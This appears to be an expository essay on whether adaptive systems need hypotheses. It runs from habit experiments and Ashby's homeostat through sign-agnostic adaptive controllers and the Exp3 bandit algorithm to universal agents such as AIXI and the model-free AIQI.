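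People may also have a model of a task without using it to choose. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) tracked participants' computer-mouse movements and found that some had learned the structure of the task although their choices showed no sign of it. So failing a behavioural test for planning doesn't show that a person has no model. The well-practised rats may likewise have known which food the lever used to bring.

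### Trying to give people habits

Adams's result suggests an experiment in which people repeat an action until they stop thinking about it. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have done this in 2009. They trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, some for one day and some for three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those who had trained for three days were less likely to stop pressing for that snack.

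De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through practice and failed every time. In one attempt, a shape on the left of a screen warned of a mild electric shock to the left wrist, which participants could prevent by pressing a left-hand pedal. The right side worked the same way. One group of 36 people had six practice trials and another of 38 had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that it was safe. Continued pressing for the safe wrist would indicate a habit, but the group with more practice did not do this more. Of the other four attempts, one used a loud noise instead of a shock, one used a task with rewards, and two used the snack procedure.

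The failures show that one well-known finding was fragile, but not that people lack habits. Ninety-nine trials is little practice compared with years of tying shoelaces, and telling people that a wrist is safe may prompt them to think. The failures also complicate the use of these tests in psychiatry. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, adjust less well than other people when an outcome loses its value, and researchers had often attributed this to strong habits. De Wit and colleagues think weak planning fits the results better. Strong habits and weak planning would produce the same behaviour, because the test measures only whether a person adjusts.

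Later experiments have had more success in producing habits, with qualifications. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) lists two more groups that failed to repeat the snack result, but reports that longer training produced habits when people played a game on their phones in daily life. The most engaged players received the most training and rewards, yet they were more likely to keep adjusting to the change. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding after only about an hour of practice. But its first experiment had to exclude about half of the participants and a later version about 30 per cent, and nobody has yet checked whether the task's results agree with other measures of habit.

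The researchers in the phone study also measured how model-free and how model-based each person's learning was. Psychologists commonly treat model-free learning as the source of habits, so people who relied on it should have been slow to adjust when the reward lost its value. In an exploratory analysis, however, model-free learning was associated with adjusting well, and model-based learning was not associated with adjusting well or poorly. If that holds up, the two-step task and the devaluation test measure different things, although researchers have often treated them as measures of the same thing.

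### A habit is not a feedback loop

These experiments compare planning with habit, not with feedback control. A thermostat is a feedback loop, so it stops heating once the error is gone. A habit has no such check. The rat that earned 500 pellets in training presses the lever because it is in the chamber with it, whether or not it still wants the food, and so it keeps working for pellets it would refuse to eat.

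In some versions of the test, feedback alone would make a rat press less after eating its fill. If the pressing were driven by a loop that kept hunger near zero, a full rat would have little error left to correct, so it would press less even without knowing which lever brings which food. Experimenters guard against this by using two levers and two foods. A loop that responded to hunger in general would reduce pressing on both levers equally, whereas an animal that knows what each lever brings gives up only the lever for the food it has just eaten.

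Model-free *learning* does correct errors, since it adjusts a stored value using the difference between the actual and predicted reward. But like the Kalman filter, it corrects a number in memory, and once training is over the habit can run without further correction.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that animals have more than one way of choosing, and that one of them uses knowledge of what actions lead to. They are much weaker evidence about whether that way of choosing is itself built from feedback loops. A follower of Powers could accept every result here and say that the rats that stopped pressing had used the imagination mode, in which a loop tries out a perception without producing movement. To test a planner against an ordinary controller, an experimenter would have to change what the action does and report the change before the first attempt. If someone tells the owner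 of the heat pump that its wires are crossed, she can press "cool" on the next cold evening and get heat on her first try, whereas her thermostat has no input for that information.

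## Controllers and learners that adapt without hypotheses

A thermostat keeps making the room colder if its heater works in reverse. The agent in the heat-pump example solved this problem by weighing two hypotheses about the valve, but a device can also solve it without representing the valve. It can change its own connections at random until the room temperature settles, or try stronger and stronger corrections of both signs. A learner can likewise come to favour the better of two actions by keeping a score for each, without a model of what produces the rewards. All of these procedures work under certain conditions, and their drawbacks help to show what an agent gains by using hypotheses.

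### Rewiring at random

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes the homeostat, a machine Ashby built that adapted to its surroundings without any insight into them. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. When a magnet swung away from its central position, its unit sent a current to each of the other three, moving their magnets. After a push, the magnets either returned to the centre or swung further and further out, depending on the direction and strength of the connections.

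Each unit also had a rotary switch with 25 positions. Each position set the unit's connections to values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, so the four switches together allowed 390,625 (25⁴) settings. When a unit's magnet swung out by about 45 degrees, its switch moved to the next position, and the switch kept moving every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The machine then kept the setting it had reached.

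In one test, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the first new switch position happened to restore stability. When he reversed it again, three positions failed before a fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he thought of only after building the machine. The switches reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place but became unstable when he removed it.

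The glass fibre example is the best argument for adapting without hypotheses. An agent that considers only normal and reversed wiring has no hypothesis that fits a valve stuck half open, so its confidence may shift back and forth between two wrong explanations. The homeostat can adapt without explaining the fault, as long as one of its switch settings works and it has enough time to reach it.

How often the controller changes its setting also matters. Suppose a heat-pump controller of this type draws a new setting at random whenever the room is below 16 degrees or above 24, and half of its settings send the right command. The wiring is reversed, and the room cools one degree at a time from 18 to 15, where the controller starts drawing. If the first draw is right, the room warms to 16 and the setting stays. If it is wrong, the room cools to 14, and even a right setting can then warm it only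 to 15 by the next step. Because 15 is still below the limit, a controller that drew again at every step would discard that good setting. Ashby warned of this danger and of the opposite one, that a device may keep a bad setting long enough for it to do serious damage.

In return, the designer has much less to specify. Ashby estimated that the designer of an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables must get at least a thousand adjustments right, while the designer of one that rewires itself has to specify only about six things.

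Ashby openly acknowledged the homeostat's failures, partly because he wanted to copy the brain and thought that animals fail in similar ways. If a certain magnet position released a powerful spring, the machine would do nothing to avoid that position, much as an animal will swallow a tasteless poison. Frost is this type of danger for the house with the water pipes, because no reading goes out of bounds until it is too late to warm the wall. The homeostat also keeps no record of its successes, so if it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it usually has to search again.

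Ashby also argued that animals must contain something like the homeostat's switches. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature, at first ignores a cloud of carmine grains. Then it bends away, briefly reverses the water current it makes, contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. Ashby reasoned that if a creature behaves regularly in one way and later regularly in another, something inside it must have stayed constant, jumped to a new value and stayed constant again. That seems right, but a person's change of mind about the wiring would also be such a jump, so the argument doesn't settle whether the inner variables that jump are hypotheses.

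### When many parts have to succeed together

Random search works for four magnets, but it can become far too slow when one setting must suit many environments. Ashby supposed that a setting has one chance in ten of suiting any given environment, and that finding a setting for one environment takes a second on average. Because the chances multiply, finding a setting that suits three environments at once takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

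He then imagined a thousand parts, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any given second:

| How the thousand parts become stable | Average time |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each keeping its success | About 33 minutes |
| All searching separately, each keeping its success | About 11 seconds |

(Ashby printed eight minutes and half a second for the last two, which don't follow from his formulas, but they contrast just as starkly with the first.) A crystal can likewise form in a solution because its molecules join one at a time. Ashby concluded that a brain can't be one large homeostat and must consist of partly independent parts.

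Whether a problem splits up in this way depends on the world, and the homeostat can't check. An agent that uses hypotheses still faces the difficulty, since a thousand uncertainties with two possibilities each give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to consider. But the agent can learn something specific from a failure, such as which way the valve is connected, whereas the homeostat just moves to its next setting.

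### Sweeping through gains of both signs

Control engineers used to assume that an adaptive controller had to start with the right sign, meaning that its designer had to know whether a positive command would raise or lower the controlled quantity. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum (1983), in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control*, showed that it didn't. Let x be the room's temperature minus 20 and let u be the heating command, with a negative u meaning "cool". The room follows

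dx/dt = ax + bu

where a is the rate at which a deviation grows by itself and b is the strength of the room's response. With normal wiring b is positive, and with reversed wiring it is negative. Neither number appears in the controller. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, give a standard version of it:

u = k² cos(k) × x

dk/dt = x²

The number k can only rise, and it rises faster the further the room is from 20 degrees. As k rises, k² makes the correction stronger and the cosine repeatedly reverses the correction's direction. k stops rising when the room reaches 20 degrees.

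Suppose the room is at 18 degrees and loses no heat, so that a is 0, and suppose b is 1 or −1. Starting from k = 0, the room goes through these temperatures:

| k | Command while the room is cold | Normal wiring | Reversed wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | 18 | 18 |
| 1.57 | Changes from "cool" to "warm" | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| 2.60 | "Warm" | 20, and k stops | 17.2 |
| 4.71 | Changes from "warm" to "cool" | – | 13.3 |
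| 6.00 | "Cool" | – | 20, and k stops |

With reversed wiring, the controller starts with the right command, "cool", which warms the room. But the correction is so weak at first that k passes 1.57 before the room reaches 20 degrees, and the controller switches to the wrong command. The room falls to 13.3 degrees before the controller switches back to the right command, now with a much higher gain.

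We can prove that this always works. The rate of change of x² is 2x × dx/dt, which equals 2(a + bk² cos k)x². Since x² is also the rate at which k rises, we can write the squared deviation in terms of k alone:

x² = x₀² + 2ak + 2b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k)

Here x₀ is the initial deviation. As k grows, the term k² sin k outgrows the others and swings between ever larger positive and negative values, so the right-hand side would eventually become negative whichever sign b has. A square can't be negative, so k must stop rising before then, and it can stop only if x goes to zero. Nikitin and Pratzel-Wolters (1991), in *Multiparameter, polynomial adaptive stabilizers*, describe this family of controllers as combining a growing gain with some form of switching.

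The proof puts no useful limit on how the controller behaves before it settles. With time in hours, its most extreme "cool" command in the reversed room would warm the room at nearly 120 degrees an hour, faster than any household heat pump could. With normal wiring, a starting error of a hundredth of a degree would grow to nearly one degree before the command changed. Brogliato (1992) calls the behaviour of such schemes before they settle "quite violent".

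Noise causes a different problem, because any reading other than exactly 20 raises k, and nothing lowers it. Fu and Barmish showed in a simulation that a small, rapid ripple in the sensor reading could destabilise a system the controller had brought under control. In the reversed room, a ripple of a quarter of a degree either way would raise k from 6 to 7.85 in two or three days, and the controller would switch back to the wrong command.

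### Searching through all linear controllers

Mårtensson (1985), in *Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, extended the idea to linear systems with any number of inputs and outputs. The designer needs to know only that some fixed linear controller with a given number of stored quantities would stabilise the system, not which one. (An integral controller has one stored quantity, its running total.) Mårtensson also removed the need to know the number of stored quantities by making the search cover controllers of different sizes.

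His controller follows a path through the space of possible gains that eventually comes as close as we like to every point in it. Its progress along the path depends on the running total of the squared outputs and commands. If one set of gains stabilises the system, so do all sets close enough to it, so the path keeps passing through regions of stabilising gains. The search also slows down as the total grows. Eventually it moves through one of these regions so slowly that the error dies away before the search can leave, and the search stops there.

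Mårtensson called this controller "absolutely useless for every practical purpose" and valued it only as a proof that adaptation is possible with so little prior knowledge. Fu and Barmish simulated a controller of this type on a system with one variable, with a = 1 and b = −1. The variable started at 1 and reached 300,000 before coming under control. A swing like that would destroy an aircraft or a boiler, so a guarantee about where the system ends up is of little use by itself.

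Fu and Barmish obtained a better guarantee by assuming more about the system. They required an upper limit on its number of variables and a bounded range for its properties, which let them prepare a finite list of gains with at least one that suits each system in the range. Their controller uses each gain for a set time and checks whether the squared output over the latest period has shrunk to a certain fraction of its earlier value. If it hasn't, the controller switches to the next gain. The system's deviation never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value, and it decays exponentially.

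More recently, Gong, Pin and colleagues have designed a controller that works when the sign is unknown and avoids Nussbaum's oscillating gain. It uses model reference adaptive control, which compares the system's behaviour with that of a reference model. This suggests that the wild swings come from Nussbaum's search method rather than from the unknown sign itself.

### Exp3

A device with no set point can still learn from rewards. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, consider a gambler choosing among several slot machines, but drop the usual assumption that each machine has fixed odds. The rewards may follow any sequence, even one an opponent chose to make the gambler do badly, as long as the sequence is settled before play begins and each reward lies between 0 and 1. One example is repeatedly choosing a route for sending data across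 a network, where the delays follow no simple statistical law.

Their algorithm, Exp3, gives each of K actions a weight, w, which starts at 1. In each round it does the following:

1. It gives each action i the probability pᵢ = (1 − γ) × wᵢ / (sum of all the weights) + γ/K.
2. It draws an action at random with those probabilities and collects the reward, r.
3. It multiplies the weight of that action by e^(γr / (K × pᵢ)) and leaves the other weights alone.

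γ guarantees every action some chance of selection, so an action that does badly at first still gets tried again. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for unlikely actions having fewer chances to gain weight. For example, an action with a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1 scores 10 on the one round in ten when the algorithm picks it and 0 on the rest, for an average of 1.

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the best value of γ is about 0.009. If the first action earns a reward of 1, its weight rises by about 0.9 per cent and the probability of choosing it rises from 0.5 to 0.502. The changes are small because a single reward may be due to chance.

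Regret is how much worse a procedure did than the best member of a stated comparison class. Here the class contains the K strategies of choosing the same action every time. Auer and colleagues prove that the expected regret of Exp3 is at most

2.63 × √(gK ln K)

where g is an upper limit on what the best action could earn, and γ has been set to suit it. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, g is at most 10,000 and the bound is about 310, or 3 per cent of the maximum reward per round. If the better action would have earned 6,000, Exp3 earns at least 5,690 on average. Over only 100 rounds the bound is 31 per cent of the maximum, so the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Auer and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better against every possible sequence.

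This is an impressive result for a procedure that predicts nothing about its surroundings, but it compares Exp3 only with choosing the same action every round, which is a very modest standard. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 on odd rounds and the other gives a reward of 1 on even rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, sticking to either action earns 5,000, so Exp3 meets its guarantee by earning about 4,700. Anyone who noticed the pattern could earn nearly 10,000.

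Auer and colleagues give a version of the algorithm whose regret is measured against the best of a pool of N strategies instead of the best single action. The regret bound grows with the square root of ln N, so squaring the number of strategies raises it by about 40 per cent. The algorithm can learn to follow "alternate, starting with the first action", but only if someone has thought of that strategy and put it in the pool.

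### When today's action changes tomorrow's options

Exp3's guarantee also becomes much less meaningful if the rewards depend on the chooser's earlier actions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives a simple example with two actions. Choosing the first action in the opening round makes both actions worthless from then on, while choosing the second makes both yield a reward of 1 in every later round. Exp3 starts with even odds, so it chooses the first action half the time and loses about 5,000 in reward on average over 10,000 rounds.

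Yet its regret by the standard definition is zero. That definition compares the reward earned with what another action would have earned in each round, given the history as it actually happened. Inside the trap every action earns nothing, so no other action would have done better. Arora and colleagues note that an algorithm could even achieve low regret by repeatedly provoking bad conditions for all actions, which would only be "learning how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that this measure has no natural interpretation when the environment reacts.

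Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares a procedure's result with what would have happened if it had followed another course from the start. In the trap, Exp3's policy regret is about 5,000. They prove that for every procedure there is some environment in which policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. That includes procedures that use hypotheses, since no procedure can avoid a trap on the first round without warning. But if the first action has a warning label, an agent with hypotheses about what the label means can avoid that action, while Exp3 has no input for the label.

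A learner can achieve low policy regret when the environment has a limited memory, meaning that its response depends only on the last few actions. The learner can repeat each action for a block of rounds and use the average result as a single reward. After the first few rounds of a block, the results no longer depend on the previous action. For two actions, 10,000 rounds and an environment with a memory of one previous action, blocks of 16 rounds give a bound of about 1,900, six times the original 310. Ashby's machine also had to wait between trials, because a setting needs time to show its effects.

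But the blocks don't help if an early choice can do permanent damage, like the one that springs the trap. The learner is also compared only with strategies that repeat one action. Where doing well requires a sequence of different actions, a learner has to take account of long-run consequences. AIQI, a theoretical agent without a model of the world, tries to do this.

### Is a trial a tacit hypothesis?

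These procedures may use hypotheses. When the homeostat's switch moves to a new position, we could say that the machine is testing the hypothesis that this setting will work, and that a magnet swinging out too far refutes it. The setting is one of several on the switch, and the machine abandons it when the results are bad. If that is enough to make the setting a hypothesis, nobody has shown that a system can adapt without hypotheses.

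The list of gains in Fu and Barmish's controller is the strongest case for this objection. Its designer sorts the possible systems into groups, chooses a gain for each group and works out how quickly the output should shrink if that gain suits the system. A failed test then shows that the system isn't in that group, so working through the list looks very much like eliminating hypotheses one at a time.

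However, the designer does most of that reasoning. The controller stores the gains, waiting times and required fractions, and when a test fails, it only moves to the next gain. A passed test doesn't show which group the system belongs to, because an earlier gain on the list may work well enough for a system from a later group, and the controller then keeps that gain.

Nussbaum's controller doesn't run this kind of test. Once it has settled, an observer can tell from k whether the wiring is normal or reversed, because cos(k) is negative if it is normal and positive if it is reversed. k is therefore a model of the wiring under the loose definition, which requires only mutual information. But the controller has only one k and can't use it to work out what a different command would do.

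Exp3 comes closer in one respect, since it keeps a weight for every action and can compare actions without taking them all. But it assigns these weights to actions, not to hypotheses about the world. Its regret bound holds even if an opponent arranges the rewards so that actions with high weights repeatedly stop yielding high rewards. Since the guarantee doesn't depend on those actions continuing to do well, there is little reason to read a high weight as the algorithm's prediction that they will.

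All of these procedures rely on assumptions. The homeostat needs a good setting to be available on its switches, Nussbaum's controller needs a response whose sign stays the same long enough for k to settle, and Exp3's bound needs rewards that don't depend on its past choices. But they don't represent alternatives to these assumptions and can't revise them. A key also works only if the lock has a certain shape, but we don't usually say it contains a hypothesis about the lock.

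Calling every trial a hypothesis would also hide the most important practical difference, which is whether a system can examine an option before acting on it. Suppose the room with the heat pump contains orchids that die below 14 degrees. With reversed wiring, Nussbaum's controller cools the room to 13.3 degrees before correcting itself, which kills the orchids. An agent that represents both wirings can work out beforehand that repeated "warm" commands might kill them, and call an electrician instead.

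## Whether a universal agent can do without a model of the world

Exp3 chooses without predicting anything, but its guarantee means little once an action can change which options are available later. Universal agents are theoretical agents that provably do well across a very broad class of environments, including ones where actions have lasting effects. Kim and Lee (2026) write in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that all established universal agents contain an explicit model of the environment. They present an agent, AIQI, that has no such model and predicts only its own future rewards.

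### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, the standard picture of general decision-making by hypotheses. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each of its hypotheses is a complete environment, a rule that gives the probability of every possible percept after any history and action. The heat-pump agent had only two hypotheses, whereas AIXI typically has one for every environment a computer program could generate, and initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

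After each percept, AIXI updates the weight of every environment:

new weight = old weight × (probability this environment gave the percept) / (weighted average of the probabilities that all the environments gave it)

It then looks for the action with the highest expected return. The return is a total of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

(1 − γ) × (reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …)

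The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the return in the same range. To find the expected return of an action, AIXI considers every percept that might follow, the best action it could then take, every percept that might follow that, and so on. Since it also works out what it would have learned by each point, it runs a test whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than the test gives up.

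No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate exactly with a mixture of all computable environments. AIXI is also optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments using AIXI's starting weights, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. For example, if AIXI expects an action to be disastrous, it may never try it and so never find out that it was safe.

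### How AIQI chooses

AIQI stands for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", where Q is the usual symbol for an action's expected return. For each available action, AIQI predicts the return it will get if it takes that action now and then behaves as it normally does. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability, τ, it picks an action at random instead.

The return that AIQI predicts covers only the next H steps, and AIQI rounds it down to a multiple of 1/M so that there are only finitely many values to predict. Suppose γ is 0.5, H is 2, M is 4 and every reward is 0 or 1. The return is then

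0.5 × (reward now + 0.5 × next reward)

and it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

AIQI predicts returns by combining many predictors, each of which assigns a probability to every possible return after any history and action. It gives more weight to the predictors that have predicted well, as AIXI does with environments.

Suppose AIQI controls the heat pump with the doubtful wiring on a cold evening, and gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is comfortable. To keep the sums short, let it have only two return-predictors. The one we can call "warm pays" gives the command "warm" a 0.8 chance of a 0.75 return and "cool" a 0.2 chance, with a return of 0 otherwise. "Cool pays" has these chances the other way round. If their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the predicted return for "warm" is

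0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.555

and for "cool" it is 0.195, so AIQI sends "warm". If the wiring is reversed and the return turns out to be 0, "warm pays" had given that result a probability of 0.2 and "cool pays" had given it 0.8. The odds on "warm pays" therefore fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1.

| Returns after "warm" so far | Weight of "warm pays" | Prediction for "warm" | Prediction for "cool" | Next command |
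|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.555 | 0.195 | Warm |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.462 | 0.288 | Warm |
| 0, 0 | 0.36 | 0.312 | 0.438 | Cool |

The earlier heat-pump agent reached the same decision by the same kind of arithmetic, but it weighed two hypotheses about the valve, from which it could predict temperatures. Neither of AIQI's return-predictors refers to a valve or a temperature.

The example leaves out the delay in calculating returns. With a horizon of two steps, the return for step 9 includes the reward at step 10, so it isn't available when AIQI chooses its action at step 10. A longer horizon leaves more returns incomplete. If AIQI inserted a return into its history at every step, the most recent returns would always be missing, and a standard sequence predictor needs all the earlier entries to predict the next one.

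AIQI therefore inserts returns only at every Nth step, where N is at least H. If N is 3, AIQI chooses its action at step 10 using a copy of its history with returns inserted at steps 1, 4 and 7. The return for step 7 depends on the rewards at steps 7 and 8, both of which it has already received. At step 11 it uses a second copy, with returns at steps 2, 5 and 8, and at step 12 a third, with returns at steps 3, 6 and 9. Each copy has its own set of weighted return-predictors, and the table shows only one of these sets.

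### What Kim and Lee prove

Kim and Lee's main theorem is that AIQI can be made nearly optimal in every environment of the class. For any tolerance ε above zero, there are settings with which, with probability one, AIQI's expected return eventually comes within ε of the best that any policy could achieve from that point, and stays there. They call this strong asymptotic ε-optimality. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, their conditions allow AIQI to explore on one step in a thousand, round returns to thousandths, look 66 steps ahead and insert a return every 104 steps.

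This is surprising because AIQI only judges which action is best now, given how it will behave later, and never compares plans. The proof first shows that AIQI's predictions become accurate if one of the competing return-predictors is correct. This step requires random exploration, because otherwise AIQI would learn the returns only of the actions it already favours. Once the predictions are accurate, AIQI would gain almost nothing by changing any single action.

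Changing several actions would therefore also gain little. If a plan departs from AIQI's normal behaviour at several points, it matches that behaviour after the last departure, so the last departure is a change to a single action and gains almost nothing. We can remove it and apply the same reasoning to the departure before it, until none are left. Discounting makes the distant future negligible, so the proof has to cover only plans of limited length. The theorem requires N to be larger than H because the extra steps allow the proof to cover longer plans.

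AIXI has no such guarantee. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, satisfies the criterion for tolerances below a quarter. Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI becomes nearly Bayes-optimal, meaning its expected return under AIXI's weighted mixture of environments comes within ε of the best possible. If several AIQI agents interact, each eventually responds almost optimally to the others, although none has an explicit model of its opponents.

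All of this depends on a **grain of truth**, which means that for each copy of the history, the set of return-predictors must include one that gives the correct probabilities. The heat-pump agent with two hypotheses would have lacked one if the valve had been stuck half open. The condition is harder to meet for AIQI than for AIXI because AIQI's returns depend on its own later actions, which depend on its return-predictors. The correct predictor therefore has to account for a system that contains it.

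Kim and Lee resolve this with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. If the environment and the return-predictors can all use the oracle, the correct predictor is in the set. This shows that the condition is consistent, but nobody could build AIQI this way. The condition is a large assumption, though it is standard in work on universal agents and is the only substantial one in the proof.

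### Mistakes that the guarantee ignores

The theorem compares AIQI with the best policy *from that point on*, given whatever AIQI has already done. Like the usual definition of regret, it therefore doesn't count the lasting harm from earlier actions. Suppose one of AIQI's two actions permanently breaks the heating. Once AIQI takes that action, the best possible return is 0, so AIQI meets the criterion from then on even though the house stays freezing.

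AIQI is also certain to end up there. If it explores on one step in a thousand and has two actions, it takes the destructive one at random with a probability of at least 0.0005 on every step. At one step an hour, it has an even chance of breaking the heating within two months. A warning label doesn't help much, because AIQI's exploratory actions don't depend on its predictions. Some of its return-predictors may predict a terrible return after the labelled action, but AIQI will then avoid that action only when it chooses by predicted return.

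Asymptotic optimality seems to carry some danger of this sort. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) mentions a result that agents satisfying strict versions of it "die with certainty" in general environments. To be sure of finding the best policy in every environment, an agent has to try things that might kill it. AIXI can decline to try them, but it then sometimes misses something good. Which approach is better depends on how dangerous the world is and how sensible AIXI's starting weights are, and theorems about behaviour in the limit don't settle the question.

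The guarantee also sets no limit on how long AIQI may take to learn. With the settings given above, the proof covers plans of up to 39 steps, and it guarantees only a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁹ that random exploration will produce any particular one. AIQI may well learn far sooner than this suggests, since many environments don't require it to find a long plan by chance. Kim and Lee list better methods of exploration as future work.

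### Learning from another player's moves

AIQI also does worse than AIXI at learning from behaviour that isn't its own. Kim and Lee illustrate this with a game of two moves, each of which can be left or right:

| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 |
| Left | Right | 1 |
| Right | Either | 0.1 |

Suppose AIQI watches someone else play many times. After opening with left, this player goes right only one time in twenty, so opening with left gives an average reward of 0.05, while opening with right gives 0.1. AIQI learns those averages, so if it took over, it would open with right and get 0.1. AIXI would learn the reward for each pair of moves and play left and then right, for a reward of 1.

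In general, AIXI is self-optimising, which means that if some policy could learn to act optimally in every environment of a class by following another player's history, AIXI can learn to do so too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI need not have this property, even approximately, because a return mixes what the environment does with what the player does next, and AIQI does not record the two separately.

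AIQI should eventually recover if it is allowed to play, because at some point it will open with left at random, and it already correctly predicts that right is the better reply. But recovery could be slow. Suppose it had watched 1,000 games that opened with left, of which 50 gave a reward of 1, and that its predictions were simple averages. It would need 56 more wins before it predicted a higher reward for left than for right. If it explored on one move in a hundred, it would open with left about once in 200 games, so those wins would take about 11,000 games.

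### The experiments

Kim and Lee compared a version of AIQI that a computer can run with an established approximation of AIXI. Both programs predicted with context tree weighting, which averages over many patterns that depend on different amounts of recent history. The AIXI program predicted percepts and used them to simulate possible futures before each move, whereas the AIQI program predicted returns without simulating anything.

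AIQI and the AIXI program played three small games, with eight runs of each. The games were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always repeats rock after winning with it, a poker game with three cards, and a search for a goal on a grid of 16 squares. Given the same computing time, AIQI collected more reward in all three games.

This is good evidence that AIQI needs little computing, but it doesn't show that AIQI learns more from the same experience. AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and the AIXI program for 10,000, only 5,000 of which were for learning. Kim and Lee also reduced the number of futures that the AIXI program simulated on the grid, to keep the running time manageable. They note that the AIXI program can play all three games optimally with orders of magnitude more computing. Their AIQI program departed from the theorem, because it set N equal to H and began by choosing nearly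 all its moves at random, gradually reducing that share to 1 per cent.

### Planning, models and utility come apart

AIXI combines three features that an agent could have separately: a model of the environment, planning by searching through possible futures, and the purpose of maximising reward. AIQI drops the model and the search. Two other theoretical agents have different combinations of these features.

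Catt and colleagues' Self-AIXI keeps the model of the environment but drops the search. It uses a weighted mixture of policies to predict its own future actions. For each action available now, it estimates the expected return if it then behaves as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. That action may be slightly better than its usual behaviour. Improvements accumulate because each action becomes part of the history from which the agent predicts its later actions.

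Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, assuming a condition they considered plausible but had not shown to hold. Kim and Lee showed that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal without that condition if it also explores at random. Its mixture of policies must still include its own policy, a requirement called a grain of truth.

In the experiments by Catt and colleagues, a program that predicted its own actions beat an AIXI approximation in three of five games and did about equally well in the other two. But each result came from a single run, and both programs still searched through simulated futures. They differed only in whether the simulated actions were random or predicted. The experiments therefore support self-prediction as an aid to planning more than as a replacement for it.

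*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) describes an agent that keeps hypotheses but drops reward as the definition of purpose. Each hypothesis is a program that generates an entire interaction, both what the world does and what the agent does. To act, the agent in effect picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and takes the action that hypothesis generates next.

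Ortega gives the example of someone learning to cook from a chef. Sometimes the chef demonstrates the next step and sometimes the learner has to take it, and the learner can't tell beforehand which it will be. A good step is the one the chef would have taken in the learner's place. The agent may observe rewards, and it can learn to maximise them if that is the pattern it finds, but it has no built-in aim of doing so.

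The agent has to treat its own actions differently from everything else it records. Suppose two hypotheses agree about how food responds to heat, but one gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent will add salt and the other gives 0.1. If the agent adds salt and counts this as evidence, the odds shift by a factor of nine towards the first hypothesis, although the agent has learned nothing about cooking. Ortega's agent therefore updates the weights on its hypotheses using only what happens in response to its actions.

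Ortega's guarantee is more definite than Kim and Lee's. If the chef follows a fixed computable rule that allows one correct step at each point, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × ln(1 / w)

where w is the weight that the agent gave the true rule at the start and ρ is the probability that the learner has to act. For a rule with a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a ρ of one half, this comes to about 69 mistakes over an unlimited time. The bound depends on the chef's not handing over the difficult steps more often than the easy ones in a way the learner can't detect. It also counts every mistake equally, so setting fire to the kitchen counts the same as adding too much salt. Ortega says plainly that it guarantees neither high reward nor safety.

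| Agent | What its rival hypotheses concern | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The environment | Highest expected return, after searching through future actions |
| Self-AIXI | The environment, and its own policy | Highest expected return if it then behaves as predicted |
| AIQI | Its own return | Highest predicted return, with random exploration |
| Ortega's agent | Whole interactions, including its own actions | By sampling what the interaction's pattern requires next |

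### Model-free but not hypothesis-free

Kim and Lee claim that asymptotic optimality "does not require an explicit world model", which is narrower than claiming that a general decision procedure can do without hypotheses. Their agent, AIQI, has no component that predicts the next percept, so it is model-free in the usual sense. Whether it also does without hypotheses depends on its return-predictors.

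Return-predictors easily pass most of the tests for a hypothesis. "Warm pays" and "cool pays" are rivals, they yield predictions, and AIQI revises their weights by Bayes' rule. It also consults them about "cool" while it is still sending "warm". It is less clear whether a return-predictor represents a way the *world* might be, since it predicts only how well things will go for AIQI after each action. But that is a fact about the world, and a return-predictor can get it wrong. So it seems fair to call return-predictors hypotheses with very narrow contents.

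An ordinary model-free learner does not use hypotheses in this sense, even though any learned value is a sort of prediction. It has a single value for each action, with no rival accounts of its returns to weigh against each other. AIQI is general because it has a very large set of rival accounts, one of which is correct, and the proof fails without such a set. Its success is therefore poor evidence that an agent can do without hypotheses.

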